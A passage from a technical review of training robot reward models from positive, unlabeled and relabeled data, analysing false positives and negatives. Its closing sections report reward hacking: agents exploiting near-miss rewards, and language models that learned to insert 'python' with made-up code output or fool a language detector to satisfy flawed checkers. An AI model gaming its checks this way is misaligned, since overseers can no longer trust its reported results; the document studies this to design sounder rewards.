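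Xu and Denil also found that, as training went on in the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected new ones. The PU discriminator continued to accept both while rejecting recorded failures. This is good evidence that the PU loss reduced memorization, and memorization was also the most likely reason false negatives did so much damage in BabyAI.

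The PU discriminator accepted a growing share of the agent's experience during training, ending close to 0.5, the chosen value of $\pi$. This match is weaker evidence that 0.5 was correct because the loss pushes the discriminator toward accepting about that share.

The method can also correct rewards that are too high. A reward model trained on a fixed set of scored images gave high rewards after the arm had dropped the banana, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. Xu and Denil trained a PU discriminator to recognize images similar to the scored ones, then set the reward to zero for all other images. With this addition, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

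*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied PU learning to a fixed collection of recorded episodes. Its method, ORIL, trains a reward model on a few demonstrations and a large unlabeled set, scores all the recordings with it, and then trains a policy without any new attempts. Each of the four tasks with a simulated arm had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. The researchers used 161 to 298 of the successes as demonstrations and hid the outcomes of all the other episodes.

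ORIL beat plain imitation on all four tasks. The more relevant comparison is with an otherwise identical version that treated the unlabeled episodes as negatives. The table shows the average total reward over three training runs for two of the tasks.

| Task | Unlabeled as negative | PU loss | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 232 | 257 | 300 |

The PU loss closed roughly a third of the gap to the true rewards on these tasks. Another way to narrow the gap is to stop the reward model from telling demonstrations apart by their opening frames. This method reached 224 on Slide but only 178 on Stack banana.

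Both studies trained a separate reward model for each task. If the model instead takes the instruction as input, many more kinds of pairs may be mislabeled, because any attempt can be paired with any instruction.

### CounterAlign

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning with swapped instructions. It trains a vision-language-action policy using only successful demonstrations, each cut into examples of an instruction, an observation and a short sequence of actions. Two discriminators then score such examples.

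The adversarial discriminator separates the demonstrator's actions from the policy's actions for the same instruction and observation. It is an ordinary GAIL discriminator, so it still treats the policy's correct actions as negatives. Only the relabeling discriminator, which learns whether actions fit an instruction, uses the PU loss. The policy's reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two discriminators' scores.

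The next table shows how the method uses each kind of example.

| Example | Condition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction and actions | none | positive |
| Different instruction, original actions | moderate similarity between instructions | negative |
| Original instruction, different actions | moderate similarity between actions | negative |
| Different instruction, with actions from one of its own demonstrations | similar scene and similar arm position | unlabeled |
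| Different instruction, original actions | very high similarity between instructions | extra training for the critic |

The method measures the similarity of instructions by behavior, not wording. For an example with observation $o$ and actions $a$, the similarity to another instruction $g'$ is

$$S(g') = \max_{(o',a')} \; S_o(o,o')\, S_a(a,a'),$$

where $(o',a')$ ranges over all the examples that belong to $g'$. $S_o$ compares features of the two observations, and $S_a$ compares the actions step by step. If a demonstration of "move the green container" contains the same movement in the same scene as "put the green container in the bowl", the similarity is high and the pair doesn't become a negative. A comparison of the words could easily miss this.

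The measure depends on which demonstrations exist. If every demonstration of "put something in the bowl" involves a spoon, the instruction may look only moderately similar to an example with the container, and the method would create a false negative. The action score is also fragile because it multiplies the cosine similarities of all the steps. Ten steps with a similarity of 0.95 each give only 0.60. Taken literally, the formula also gives a perfect score to two sequences that move in exactly opposite directions if the number of steps is even, because the minus signs cancel.

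In the unlabeled examples, the observation stays the same, but the instruction and actions both come from another demonstration. Those actions carried out that instruction in a similar scene, from a similar arm position, so they may work here too. But if a bowl is a few centimeters further left than it was in that demonstration, they may miss it, so the correct label is uncertain.

The relabeling discriminator minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss, which uses the negatives, and the PU loss, which uses the unlabeled examples. A further term discourages scores very close to 0 or 1, which would make the reward less useful. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) studies how to add known negatives to positive and unlabeled data when those negatives represent only some of the possible ones. Recorded robot failures are biased in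 this way, since a robot that keeps grabbing the tape provides many failures involving tape and few of any other kind.

The critic, a network that predicts future reward, trains on the demonstrations and on copies of them with near-identical instructions, which the method assumes the actions also satisfy. The two discriminators still calculate the copies' rewards, so the copies don't automatically count as successes. However, the same threshold separates the copies from the negatives, so a tiny difference in similarity can turn a negative into an example the method assumes is correct.

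### What the unlabeled examples added

Kondoh and colleagues trained on LIBERO and tested on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Averaged across four groups of tasks, CounterAlign succeeded 41% of the time with new positions and 41% with changed tasks, compared with 27% and 25% for imitation. New appearances and new wording made little difference to either method, perhaps because a policy can often handle both by repeating movements it has memorized.

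On a physical robot, CounterAlign outperformed imitation on all four tasks by 5 to 25 percentage points, with ten trials per task. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark with larger and more varied training data, the average number of tasks completed in a row rose only from 3.93 to 4.03.

Much of the improvement was achieved without swapping. The adversarial discriminator and the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone reached 38% success with new positions and 31% with changed tasks.

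The effect of the unlabeled examples is less clear. The table compares two versions of the method that differ only in whether the relabeling discriminator used these examples. The critic received no extra instructions in either version.

| LIBERO-PRO test | Unlabeled examples | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New positions | no | 55% | 63% | 38% | 8% | 41.0% |
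| New positions | yes | 54% | 47% | 37% | 12% | 37.5% |
| Changed task | no | 65% | 18% | 41% | 19% | 35.8% |
| Changed task | yes | 66% | 29% | 47% | 20% | 40.5% |

Success rose in all four groups when the task changed but fell in three of the four when the positions changed. The average of all sixteen scores, including those for appearance and wording, fell from 64.1% to 63.7%. Kondoh and colleagues describe the unlabeled examples as a further improvement, but that holds only for changed tasks.

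With 100 trials per score, chance could explain most of these differences. The rise from 41% to 47% on Goal is smaller than the standard error of about 7 points. The fall from 63% to 47% on Object is more than twice the standard error, but one difference that large among sixteen comparisons isn't very surprising.

If the pattern is real, the way the method builds the unlabeled examples might explain it. The discriminator can learn from these examples which actions belong to other instructions, which should help when the task changes. But the examples also contain actions that were correct for slightly different object positions, and if the discriminator accepts these, the reward could become less sensitive to position. Kondoh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

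The comparison also can't show whether treating examples as unlabeled works better than treating them as negative, because the version without unlabeled examples left them out instead of labeling them negative. Both versions treated swapped instructions of moderate similarity as negative, so the experiment doesn't test PU learning on ordinary instruction swaps.

### Choosing the share of positives

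The PU loss requires a value for $\pi$, and Kondoh and colleagues don't report theirs. Xu and Denil chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking by trial and error, which requires another way to tell which policies are good. In their lifting experiments, the discriminator rejected nearly everything when $\pi$ was too low and accepted nearly everything when it was too high.

Small errors in the assumed share of positives may not matter much. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values up to 20% too high or too low, and values that were too low generally did more harm. On three of the four datasets, a value slightly above the true one worked best, probably because it reduced overfitting. ORIL assumed a share of 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of its robot episodes were successful, and it still did better than training without the PU loss.

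Xu and Denil note that $\pi$ should also rise as the agent's policy improves, but they kept it fixed. Suppose a share $s$ of the agent's stored attempts succeed and look like the demonstrations. If the chosen $\pi$ is lower than $s$, the ideal score of a success is $\pi/s$.

| Share that succeed, $s$ | Attempts as negatives | PU loss, $\pi = s$ | PU loss, $\pi$ fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
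| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

A fixed value of 0.5 therefore gives little protection once the agent is good, which is when most of its attempts are false negatives. Early in training, it can instead remove too much of the penalty on real failures. At $s = 0.1$, if the successes score 0.99, the maximum cancels the penalty on failures until they score above about 0.87, so the discriminator could reward many failures.

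A running estimate of the success rate would help. Researchers often measure this rate already for commanded instructions. For swapped instructions, $\pi$ is the share of swaps that are false negatives, which a person could estimate by checking a random sample.

There is also a simple way to get $\pi$ wrong by accident. In the table of three attempts and four instructions, six of the twelve pairs are successes, and relabeling identifies three of them. Moving those three out of the unlabeled set leaves three successes among nine pairs, so the share drops from a half to a third. In general, if a share $c$ of the successes are known and removed, $\pi$ falls to

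$$\frac{(1-c)\pi}{1-c\pi}.$$

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many comparisons of PU methods overlook this. They recommend putting the known positives back into the unlabeled set when calculating the loss, which raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 82.0% to 85.5% on one image dataset. None of the seventeen algorithms they compared was best in every case, and some of the older, simpler ones did well.

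### When the known positives are not typical

Even the correct $\pi$ is not enough if the known positives differ from the hidden ones. Most PU methods assume that every success is equally likely to receive a label. Hindsight captions break this assumption because a captioner chooses what to mention.

Suppose the unlabeled pairs are split evenly between "put the tape in the bowl", which is true of 5% of attempts, and "move something", which is true of 90%. Overall, $\pi$ is 0.475. About 95% of the successful pairs involve "move something", but suppose that only half of the captions do, because the captioner prefers specific instructions. The ideal score for a success at "move something" is then

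$$\frac{\pi p}{u} = \frac{0.475 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53.$$

Treating all the unlabeled pairs as negatives also gives 0.53, so the PU loss barely helps for this instruction. A system could calculate the loss separately for each instruction, with its own $\pi$, but it would need enough known positives for each one, and small shares are hard to estimate. If a person checks 100 pairs for an instruction that is true of 5% of attempts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, or nearly half of the share.

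The captioner may also be more likely to label some positives than others for the same instruction. Bekker and Davis describe the common case where positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. Similarly, a captioner may report that a robot moved a mug across the table but overlook a small nudge.

If the labeled successes were a random sample of all successes, even a classifier that treated every unlabeled pair as negative would rank pairs in the correct order, as Bekker and Davis explain. The PU loss would then help by correcting the size of the scores and reducing memorization. When labeling is selective, the order can be wrong. Suppose a captioner mentions 80% of successes with the tape but only 10% of those with the mug. A classifier that predicts which pairs have labels would give a certain success with the mug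 a score of 0.1, and an attempt with the tape that has a 50% chance of being a success a score of 0.4.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that classifiers got worse when they wrongly assumed positives were labeled at random. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports better results from modeling how likely each positive was to be labeled. For hindsight captions, a person could list everything that happened in a sample of videos and measure how often the captioner mentioned each kind of event. Weighting each known positive by the inverse of that rate would make a mug example count eight times as much as a tape example, but no weight can make up for a kind of success that the captioner never mentions.

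A reward model can also learn without negatives. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next under a given instruction. The reward is high when the actual change is similar in direction and size to the predicted one. This avoids false negatives and the need to choose $\pi$, but it relies even more on the positives being typical, since a robot that succeeds by an unusual route may not match the prediction.

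## Training the reward model on relabeled successes

A relabeled failure can give a reward model two labeled pairs from one video. In video $\tau_1$, the robot arm was supposed to put the green container in the bowl ($g_1$) but put the tape there ($g_2$). The pair $(\tau_1, g_1)$ is labeled negative and $(\tau_1, g_2)$ positive.

### Keep, replace or drop the failure

A designer can keep both the positive and negative pairs, or replace the negative pair with the positive one whenever the captioner supplies a hindsight instruction. A designer who distrusts the failure labels might instead drop all of them, even for attempts without a caption, and create negatives only by swapping instructions.

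The table shows the number of positive and negative pairs under each option, before any swapping. In the first example, 50 of 100 attempts succeed and the captioner describes 25 of the 50 failures. In the second, all 100 attempts fail and the captioner describes 80 of them.

| Treatment | Stored for $\tau_1$ | Half succeed: positive / negative | None succeed: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
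| No relabeling | $g_1$ negative | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 |
| Keep both | $g_1$ negative, $g_2$ positive | 75 / 50 | 80 / 100 |
| Replace | $g_2$ positive | 75 / 25 | 80 / 20 |
| Drop all failures | $g_2$ positive | 75 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

Keeping both pairs forces the model to use the instruction. A model that uses only the video must give $(\tau_1, g_1)$ and $(\tau_1, g_2)$ the same score. Its loss is lowest when that score is 0.5, and even then it is 0.69 on each pair. A model that also uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero.

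Ordinary failures do much less to make a reward model use the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues removed the instruction from their reward model in *Dream2Reward*, it still scored a random success above a random failure 80% of the time, down from 95%, where guessing gives 50%. Many failures evidently look like failures whatever the task was. A model without the instruction could only guess on a test made of pairs like $(\tau_1, g_1)$ and $(\tau_1, g_2)$, which differ only in the instruction.

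But keeping both pairs doesn't force the model to watch the video. If the robot never succeeds at $g_1$, and $g_2$ appears only as a caption, the model can label every pair correctly from the text alone. To prevent this, each instruction needs both positive and negative examples. The attempt $\tau_3$, which put the container in the bowl, can supply the missing ones:

| Attempt | $g_1$: "put the green container in the bowl" | $g_2$: "put the tape in the bowl" |
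|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | negative (recorded failure) | positive (caption) |
| $\tau_3$ | positive (recorded success) | negative (swap) |

With these four pairs in equal numbers, the model can't predict the label from the video or the instruction alone. The wording of captions can also reveal the label. If people write the commands and a VLM writes the captions, the model may learn that text in the VLM's style is usually positive. Rewriting both in one style would remove this clue.

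Replacing the failure deletes $(\tau_1, g_1)$, the kind of hard negative that reward models seem to lack most. Two experiments suggest that recorded or simulated failures are worth keeping. *DenseReward* (2026) trains a model on simulated successes, failures and recoveries to predict a robot's progress. Without the failures, the model's average error rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Liang and colleagues found that extra failure data improved Robometer, and that policies trained with the improved version learned two simulated tasks in fewer attempts than policies trained with the ablated versions. Neither experiment relabeled the failures, so they don't compare the three treatments.

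Replacing failures with relabeled successes also raises the share of positives in the training data. Suppose the gripper often blocks the camera, so the model can't tell whether the object landed in the bowl. Its best score for such a video is the share of similar pairs that are positive. If these pairs follow the overall mix in the first example, the score is 0.5 without relabeling, 0.6 with both pairs and 0.75 with replacement. A system that rewards every score above 0.5 would then reward attempts whose outcome is unclear. Sampling equal numbers of positives and negatives corrects the balance but doesn't restore the deleted failures.

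### When the two labels contradict each other

Keeping both pairs assumes that the failure label is correct. Suppose a faulty success detector marks $\tau_3$ as a failure at $g_1$, and the captioner correctly describes it as "put the green container in the bowl". The same pair is now labeled both negative and positive, and its ideal score is 0.5. If the captioner writes "place the green container inside the bowl", the contradiction is harder to find.

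The contradiction can also arise when the caption isn't a paraphrase of the command. If an attempt at "put something in the bowl" is labeled a failure but captioned "put the tape in the bowl", the caption entails the command, so the label and the caption can't both be right.

When a caption contradicts a failure label, either one could be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recorded failures are really successes, and that the captioner returns the commanded instruction for 80% of these and for 5% of the 980 real failures. Then 16 contradictions come from wrong failure labels and 49 from wrong captions, so the caption is wrong in about three out of four contradictions. If 100 of the 1,000 failure labels were wrong, the numbers would be 80 and 45, and the caption would usually be right.

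The safest choice is to remove both labels until a better judge has looked at the attempt. In the first case, this affects only 65 of the 1,000 attempts. Replacing the failure label would turn all 49 wrong captions into false positives and leave no conflicting label.

### Keeping failures in language agents

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) keep the original failures alongside the relabeled attempts. Their system builds a collection of written advice that a language-model agent can consult, rather than training a reward model, but the labels play a similar role.

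The system samples equal numbers of passed and failed attempts. For each failure, a language model summarizes what the agent did and writes a new task that this behavior would have solved. The agent then attempts the new task, and a grader marks the result. Another model reads each graded attempt and extracts advice about what to avoid if it failed or what to do if it passed, so similar behavior can yield both kinds of advice.

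About half of the failures became passes in this way, and Kirtania and colleagues report that the mix moved from 50/50 to roughly 66% passes and 33% failures. These figures are not quite consistent, so the size of the shift toward passes is unclear. If half of the failures convert, adding the new passes to the original data gives 60% passes, and replacing the old failures gives 75%.

With the best search method, relabeling improved the agents' success rates on all three benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Building the collection with relabeling took about 40% more language-model calls, partly because the agent made extra attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the new labels from the benefit of more experience.

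The extra attempts are also useful because they test the rewritten task. Relabeling the old attempt relies on the caption being accurate, whereas here the agent has to carry out the new task, and it fails about half the time. A robot could do the same by taking $g_2$ as its next command, although each test would require a real attempt.

### A reward function learned from descriptions

Few studies directly test reward models trained on relabeled failures. Xu and colleagues, for example, train the policy on their hindsight instructions, but not the VLM that scores the attempts. The closest test comes from IMAGINE, a method by Colas and colleagues in which a simulated caregiver describes what the agent achieved.

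In IMAGINE, the agent moves around a two-dimensional world with three objects at a time. It can grasp objects, and it can make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water. It chooses its own goal for each episode. The caregiver's full list of descriptions supplies the positive pairs for the reward model, and the other instructions the agent has heard so far supply the negatives. If the agent missed its own goal, that goal is normally among the negatives, so IMAGINE keeps both the failure and the relabeled success.

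The training batches also prevent the reward model from relying on the instruction alone. For each instruction, 20% of the examples are positive, so the instruction's text by itself doesn't help predict the label.

A good reward function required a suitable network architecture as well as correct labels. Colas and colleagues compared two networks on the same 50,000 recorded attempts, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A network that examines each object separately scored 0.98 on familiar instructions and 0.64 on new ones. A network that processes the whole scene together scored 0.60 and 0.22, and was too inaccurate to train a policy.

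The better reward function could train the policy to do something the caregiver never described. The agent had received descriptions of growing animals, which accept food or water, but not of growing plants, which need water. At first it brought plants either one. The reward function also recognized growth in plants, so it rewarded only the attempts with water, and the agent gradually learned to bring water. The reward function failed on instructions containing "flower", a word that had never appeared in a description, and the agent couldn't learn them.

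The reward function also selects the goals for hindsight replay. For each stored step, it checks 40 candidate goals and, half the time, substitutes one that it classifies as achieved, if there is one. The same function therefore both relabels steps and rewards them, and checking many candidates increases the effect of its errors. Suppose a state satisfies 2 of the 40 candidates and the function wrongly accepts 2% of the other 38. On average it accepts 0.76 false goals along with the 2 true ones, so more than a quarter of the accepted goals are wrong. The caregiver limits these errors by leaving out the false goal when the agent produces such a state again, which turns the pair of state and goal into a negative example.

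This correction depends on complete descriptions. Colas and colleagues tested a less thorough caregiver that gave one correct description and one marked as incorrect per episode. On new instructions, the agents did about as well as agents that received full descriptions but never practiced imagined goals, which succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 76% for the full method. But the descriptions marked as incorrect were always truly incorrect, so this experiment reduced the amount of feedback without creating false negatives.

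A captioner that mentions only some achievements would create them if the system still treated everything unmentioned as a failure. With 20% positives per instruction, there are four negatives for every positive. If a share $h$ of those negatives are really successes that look like the labeled ones, their ideal score is

$$D = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8h} = \frac{1}{1+4h}.$$

Suppose an instruction is true of a third of all episodes. If the captioner mentions it half the time when it is true, $h$ is 20% and the score is 0.56. If the captioner mentions it only a quarter of the time, $h$ is 27% and the score is 0.48, just below IMAGINE's threshold of 0.5, so the agent would no longer get a reward for doing it. For an instruction that is true of only 2% of episodes, the scores at the same two rates are 0.96 and 0.94, so the score drops most for common instructions, as with instruction swapping.

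### How a caption error becomes a reward

A false caption can do more damage when it is used to train a reward model than when a policy imitates the mislabeled attempt once. Suppose the robot sometimes drops the tape just beside the bowl, and the captioner describes 20% of these near misses as "put the tape in the bowl". The reward model is trained on them as positives and starts to reward similar attempts. Dropping the tape nearby is easier than placing it in the bowl, so the policy does it more often, and the captioner receives more near misses to mislabel.

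If the data contain 10 real successes and 10 near misses, the captioner produces 12 positives for the instruction, of which 83% are correct. If the policy then shifts to 10 real successes and 80 near misses, the captioner produces 26 positives, of which only 38% are correct. It mislabels 20% of near misses in both cases, so an accuracy check on the original attempts would miss the problem.

Recorded failures can interrupt this loop. Suppose a robot told to "put the tape in the bowl" has 100 near misses, and a person marks them all as failures. The captioner gives 20 of them a paraphrase of the command, 40 a correct caption such as "move the tape", and the other 40 no caption. The next table shows the ideal score for a near miss at the original command if the reward model treats the paraphrases as equivalent to the command and can't tell the 100 attempts apart.

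| Treatment | Positive pairs | Negative pairs | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 20 | 100 | 0.17 |
| Replace | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Drop all failures | 20 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, a captioner that is wrong 20% of the time produces a reward model that is wrong every time, unless swapped instructions happen to supply some negative examples. The same happens under all three treatments if nobody has yet given the robot this command, because there are no recorded failures to use. This is another reason to try giving the robot hindsight instructions as real commands.

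The correction works only if the failure labels come from somewhere other than the captioner. If one VLM both captions and scores the attempt, both answers rely on the same video and can contain the same mistake, such as when the bowl's rim hides the tape. Xu and colleagues' method uses a separate scoring query with an "unsure" option, but that doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. Ding therefore requires two different models to agree.

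A reward model trained on the captions can't provide an independent check on them either. If its judgments match the captioner's on new videos, it may only have learned the captioner's errors. An independent check needs information from another source, such as a second camera, the simulator's state or a person in the room. Cideron and colleagues' agent had such a check because its environment provided true rewards.

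### Which errors do more harm

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that false positives harm an agent more than false negatives. They tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must complete a long sequence of steps, such as climbing ladders and collecting a key, before it can leave through a door. They wrote simulated reward models that read the game's internal state, which let them add specific errors to otherwise correct rewards for following instructions.

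In the table, the exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score is higher when an agent earns more reward sooner.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO alone) | – | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
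| Exploration bonus, with small rewards for getting near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus, with rewards for steps done out of order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The small rewards for near misses encouraged the agent to fall off ledges close to its targets. When the order of the steps didn't matter, the agent kept walking toward the exit without the key it needed.

Huang and colleagues treat training with the exploration bonus alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since the agent then gets no instruction rewards. Removing those rewards lowered the learning score only from 0.608 to 0.550, but the agent could already solve the task using the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, removing the instruction rewards reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. False negatives therefore do little harm only if the agent has another way to learn, which a robot that depends on its reward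 model may not have.

Another test compared removing a share of the correct rewards with adding small false rewards over the same share of the map. The false rewards did more harm, but the two error rates aren't equivalent, because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of a short list of targets.

Their experiments show that a learned reward model can do well on test data and still make an agent perform worse. In Crafter, the predecessor of Craftax, a fine-tuned model had a precision of 98% on test pairs, but the agent trained with it scored 9.4, compared with 16.8 for PPO without it. Some of this gap came from the instructions, which set a fixed order of tasks and didn't account for events such as zombie attacks. The test pairs also came from expert play, while a learning agent gets into many situations that experts never do.

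Huang and colleagues propose giving a single reward when the reward model's score passes a strict threshold, and reducing that reward for instructions the model accepts often. On a navigation task in MiniGrid, the strict threshold raised the agent's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the reduction raised it further to 37.5. In Crafter, the reduction lowered the agent's score from 10.7 to 8.0, because the agent has to repeat tasks such as drinking water to survive. Frequent acceptance can indicate false positives, but it can also mean that the agent often follows the instruction correctly.

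In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random errors from systematic ones. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers that had the right answers but made errors by design. The table shows the share of new problems the models answered correctly after training with some of these checkers.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
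|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

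Random errors did limited damage, and for OLMo random false negatives were worse than random false positives. Systematic false positives were much more harmful, because the model could learn to trigger them. When the checker accepted answers within a fixed distance of the correct value, it soon accepted nearly every answer. Training then stalled because equal rewards give no gradient, as in a group of robot attempts that all succeed.

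The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from the behavior that accompanies each word. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. To include "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would receive from a perfect checker. If $C(t)$ is negative, answers with the pattern are worse than average. Across about 60 training runs with different three-word phrases, rewarding a common phrase with a negative $C(t)$ tended to make performance collapse. A common phrase with a positive $C(t)$ usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

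The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of final performance. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final performance. This suggests measuring which failures a captioner accepts and how often the policy already produces them, rather than relying on the captioner's average accuracy.

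Systematic false negatives mostly slowed training down. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the models recovered because it still accepted some correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated words. Egashira and colleagues note that training can't improve performance in a domain where the checker rejects everything. Similarly, a captioner that never mentions small nudges could prevent the policy from learning to nudge a mug if the system treats unmentioned instructions as failed.

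These experiments used fixed checkers and arithmetic problems, whereas a reward model that keeps training on new captions could recover from an error or make it worse. The study still suggests how often an independent check might be necessary. Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten mostly repaired the errors that had caused a plateau. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.
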